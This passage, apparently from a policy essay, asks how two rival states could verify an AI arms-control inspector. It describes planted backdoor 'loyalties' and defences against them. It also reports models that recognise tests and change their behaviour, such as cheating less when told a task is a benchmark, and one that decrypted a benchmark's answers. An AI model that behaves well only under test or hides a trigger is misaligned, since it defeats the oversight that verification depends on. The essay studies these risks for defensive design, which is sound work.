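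The game also depends on a random trigger. If the attacker chooses the trigger, defence can become impossible, and A would certainly choose its own misspelling. The countries could limit that choice by having software replace job names and other labels with random ones after both have committed to the weights, but A would still control the rest of the record.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) try to remove a fault without finding it, which they compare to washing one's hands without looking for germs. In one example, a program adds numbers, with wraparound at some limit, and gets 15% of sums wrong at random. To add 17 and 25 with wraparound at 100, the user picks a random number, say 61, and asks the program for 17 + 61, which is 78, and 25 − 61, which wraps around to 64. The program then adds 78 and 64 to get 42, the right answer. Each attempt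 uses three sums, so it goes wrong at most about 39% of the time, and a majority vote over many attempts is almost always right. The user hardly ever asks the program for 17 + 25 itself, so it does not matter whether the program gets that sum wrong.

This works because sums have a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain other simple rules. Their motivating case is close to an AI inspector. A tax authority buys a model to screen returns, and the supplier has built in a secret list of people whose returns always pass. But they don't claim to have solved that case, and they call their evidence for real models preliminary. Only one of the two rules A and B agreed on, the ceiling on computation, has such a structure, and an ordinary program can check it.

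They also explain why a simpler remedy fails. An inspector could read many slightly altered copies of a record and go with the majority verdict, but whoever planted the loyalty could have corrupted the verdicts on all the similar records too.

Christiano and colleagues assume that the trigger is picked at random, although the attacker can choose the kind of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose which input to corrupt, but they assume that nobody has rigged the ordinary data. A country that planted a loyalty and also writes the records would control both the trigger and the data, so neither defence's guarantee covers A and B.

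### Inspectors that recognise a test

A clean result means little if the inspector can tell it is being tested and changes its behavior. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial model families compared.

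The models were partly picking up on writing style. In a separate experiment with transcripts of real use, which AI had written a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. If B uses one AI system to forge all its test records, the inspector may be able to recognise that system's style.

Starting from a model made in the other country would not avoid the problem. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that, within months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models.

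A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge, and the evidence on whether models do act on it is mixed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far had "only modest behavioral effects". In its report on Mythos 5.2 five months later, reviewers with access to the model's internals judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. The report does not give the size or direction of the effect, an omission that cheema (2026) criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

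peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly in one task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that called the task part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but a drop that large in an inspector would ruin an acceptance test.

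A and B cannot simply correct for the effect, because its direction varies between models. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests when told that safety researchers would review its answer. A Chinese model, qwen3-235B, became 22 points more likely to refuse.

Searching the inspector's written reasoning for remarks about tests would not help much either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models and could tell tests from ordinary use by the internal activity of all six. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of test awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the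 model's output mentioned being tested so often. A and B should allow for this by letting a tester declare a test inconclusive, which would count as neither a pass nor a veto.

More testing of the same kind does not solve the problem. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, points out that if clues reveal when a model is being tested, a model that is honest only during tests can give the same results on every test as an honest one. Santos-Grueiro trained models to make such clues harder to use. This reduced the bad behaviour, but the method offers no guarantees, and in models with a planted trigger the clue sometimes remained readable inside the model.

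White-box access offers another partial remedy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test recognition the blind spot of any method based on behaviour. It cites an experiment in which Hua and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of a model trained to behave differently in tests. The model then behaved in a test as it did with real users. This gives B one more reason to insist on access to the weights.

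The countries can also make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test runs that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. A and B have an advantage because an inspector reads files, and both countries have plenty of genuine ones. Each can take its own lawful records, insert a breach and mix the result into a live trial. If they keep inserting breaches after they adopt the inspector, it can never safely assume that testing is over.

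The rivals should keep the test's correct answers off any machine the inspector can reach. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which a model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Suppose half of all seriously flawed inspectors would recognise the acceptance test and behave well until it ended. A's chance of finding a flaw would fall from 60% to 30%, and the chance of a flaw after a clean test would rise from 4.3% to 7.2%. Realistic tests reduce this loss, but they don't help detect a loyalty triggered by a secret phrase. An inspector with such a loyalty can pass without recognising the test, because no test contains the phrase.

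### Why a long clean run proves little

Even an inspector that behaves the same way in tests and in use can't show a very low failure rate in any practical amount of time. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what an observer should expect after a program has run without failure for a time t₀. If the observer began with no idea of the failure rate, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

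t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a clean 30-day trial, the chance of another clean 30 days is only 50%, and the chance of a clean year is 30/395, or about 8%.

The target for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The observer would need to watch for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to expect an even chance of going that long without a failure. Strong prior confidence could replace some of the waiting, but the resulting confidence would then come almost entirely from the prior belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to expect a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must already expect them before the test begins.

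Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. In data from a military command system, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. This happens because faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found and repaired early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also add new faults, and there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program.

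A good record with earlier inspectors helps a little. If the joint team had built four inspectors and all proved sound, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance that the fifth is sound at 5/6, or 83%. This assumes the fifth is the same sort of product as the others, which Littlewood and Strigini consider very hard to establish for software.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and noted that faster computers had made much larger tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the test equipment works and whether the answers used for marking are right. An AI inspector could read 300 million records in a trial, but no panel could check the correct verdict on all of them. Littlewood and Strigini denied that one numerical limit applies to all software, and they suggested that some systems could start work under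 less demanding requirements, as an open political decision about acceptable risk.

### Deterrence by an imperfect inspector

An inspector that misses some breaches can still prevent cheating. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell designed cryptographic protocols for parties that will cheat only if they expect to get away with it. They think this describes many political and diplomatic settings. Their protocols guarantee that the other party has at least a fixed probability, called the deterrence factor, of catching any attempt to cheat.

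In the basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation. The second party opens one at random to check it and uses the other. If the first party doctors one copy, it has a 50% chance of being caught. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, the chance rises to 90%.

The break-even point is the same as for hiding a flaw. If B would lose three times as much as it could gain, a 25% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. Even a poor detector, one that catches 60% of secret training runs, would deter B comfortably. Cankaya applies the same reasoning to rival states, and adds that the inspecting side has to catch only one of a cheat's attempts to expose it.

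The argument is much weaker if B privately knows of a flaw in the inspector. Suppose the inspector catches 90% of ordinary breaches, but A thinks there is a 20% chance that B has a trick that always works. For A, the average chance of catching B is 72%, far above 25%. But B knows whether it has a trick, so it will obey if it faces the 90% chance of being caught and cheat if it has a trick that reduces that chance to almost zero. By A's estimate, there is still a 20% chance that the inspector does not deter B at all, and raising the 90% to 99% would not change this. Aumann and Lindell's protocol avoids the problem because a cheat has to prepare both copies before learning which one the other party will open.

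A and B can restore some of that uncertainty. Independent checks, such as human visits and measurements of power use, would deter B even if it had a perfect trick, provided they had a 30% chance of exposing a secret run. A second inspector, built on a different model, could also reread a random 5% of records, chosen after B has committed to them. If a secret run leaves 50 records, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one. B would then need a trick that fools both inspectors, which is harder, though attacks often carry over between models.

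Commitments also let A demand the original records years later. B would have to worry that a better inspector could then detect a trick that works today. This works only if the agreement forbids B from deleting the records and treats a missing one as a serious breach.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they let B pass off a true alarm as another error. Aumann and Lindell require that their protocol never accuse an honest party, which an AI inspector can't guarantee. B is therefore deterred by the chance of being blamed, which is lower than the chance of detection. If the inspector catches 60% of secret runs but B avoids blame for 70% of those, the chance of blame is 18%, below the 25% needed. At that rate of detection, investigators would have to establish blame for at least 42% of the runs the inspector catches.

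Cankaya proposes first testing the system to learn its typical false alarms and their causes. The countries would then agree on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last, that must end in a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating. The steps might be to repeat the check on other machines, then have a panel read the disputed passage, and finally visit the site. Each step needs a deadline, and the agreement should count a refusal against the country that refuses.

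The number of alarms is useful evidence too. If a country's lawful records normally cause ten false alarms a month, the chance of 20 or more in a given month is only about 0.3%. A cheat could hide one or two true alarms among the false ones, but not many every month.

### Matching the use to the evidence

The evidence for an inspector has to be stronger when a mistake would do more harm.

| Permitted use | Evidence to require | Cost of a false alarm |
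|---|---|---|
| Advice to each government | Each country's own clean test | Officials waste some time |
| Trigger for human inspection | The same, plus a live trial with few enough alarms to investigate | Inspectors visit an innocent site and may see secrets |
| Binding finding of a breach | For each finding, confirmation by people who have read the original records, plus independent evidence | An innocent country takes the blame |
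| Automatic penalties | An error rate far below anything a feasible test can show | Sanctions or retaliation begin before anyone checks |

Checks for leaks must be equally strict for all four uses, because the inspector reads the same secret records even when it only gives advice.

An alarm on its own should not bind anyone. Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that B is running a secret programme this year. If B is, the inspector has a 60% chance of raising an alarm that survives routine checks. If B is not, the chance is 2%. Out of 1,000 years like this, 50 would include a secret programme and 30 of those would produce an alarm, but so would 19 of the other 950. An alarm would therefore be right 61% of the time, which easily justifies a visit but would make sanctions reckless. If separate evidence, such as unexplained power use, were equally strong, the two together would be right about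 98% of the time.

Automatic penalties would also encourage attacks. Anyone who could plant a loyalty in the inspector or insert false text into a rival's records could have that rival punished before a person looked at the case.

The countries also have to decide what a clean report permits. An inspector with a planted loyalty would report that all is well, so such reports are not enough reason to cancel human inspections. A pass could justify fewer routine visits, but the countries should still make some random visits, including to sites where the inspector has found nothing.

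Littlewood and Strigini suggest less demanding requirements at first, which would suit an AI inspector. It could give advice for the first six months while people continue the existing inspections, which would also show how often the two disagree. If the false alarms proved manageable, its reports could trigger visits. After another year, the countries could let a panel use its reports as evidence in binding findings. No current evidence supports moving on to automatic penalties.

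### When a pass should lapse

A pass covers one package, used on one kind of record, against the attackers that existed at the time of the test. If any of these changes, the countries have to repeat some or all of the test.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, including repairs and different rounding | The whole test |
| New rules or instructions | The whole test |
| New tools, output filter or chips | Leak checks and cases with known answers, then the whole test if any verdict changes |
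| New kinds of records, such as those from an unfamiliar training method | Sampling on those records, and a search for breaches they could hide |
| A flaw in another inspector built on the same underlying model | A test for that flaw, with the inspector limited to advice until it is finished |
| Theft of the weights | A new search, because the thief can practise at home |
| Much stronger attack tools | A new search |

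The row on new kinds of records follows from Littlewood and Strigini's warning that a program's reliability in one setting doesn't predict its reliability in another. An honest country can unintentionally start producing new kinds of records when its engineers adopt a new method, so each country should have to give notice before its records change, without saying why.

Stronger attack tools are harder to define, and a country that wants to suspend inspections could claim to have seen some. The countries could settle such claims with a fixed set of practice models containing planted flaws. If a newly released AI tester finds at least a quarter more of those flaws than the best tester used in the last search, the search has to be repeated. A neutral team should keep the practice models secret and replace them regularly, so that no new tester has seen the answers.

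A pass also needs an expiry date, because a rival can keep looking for tricks after the test ends. Suppose A's clean test has left a 4.3% chance that B has a usable trick, and each month of further work gives B another 1% chance of finding one. The chance that B has a trick rises to 9.9% after six months, 15.1% after a year and 24.8% after two years. Half a year of use would undo almost everything the test achieved. The 1% is only a guess, but AI abilities change quickly. Four days before writing about Fable 5.2, peralice published a post on models that often kept cheating even when they were obviously being tested.

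A pass could therefore reasonably last six months. A full test can take 32 weeks, so renewal has to be shorter. If the fingerprint is unchanged, the countries could spend two weeks sampling fresh records, six weeks searching with the newest tools and one week deciding. They would start in the fourth month to leave time for an extension if the power fails or machines arrive late. Every two years, they should replace the inspector with one built on a different model, even if the current one has never failed a test.

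If a pass expires before the countries renew it, the inspector should go back to only giving advice. Human inspectors should take over its other work until a new pass is in force, as they would after a veto.
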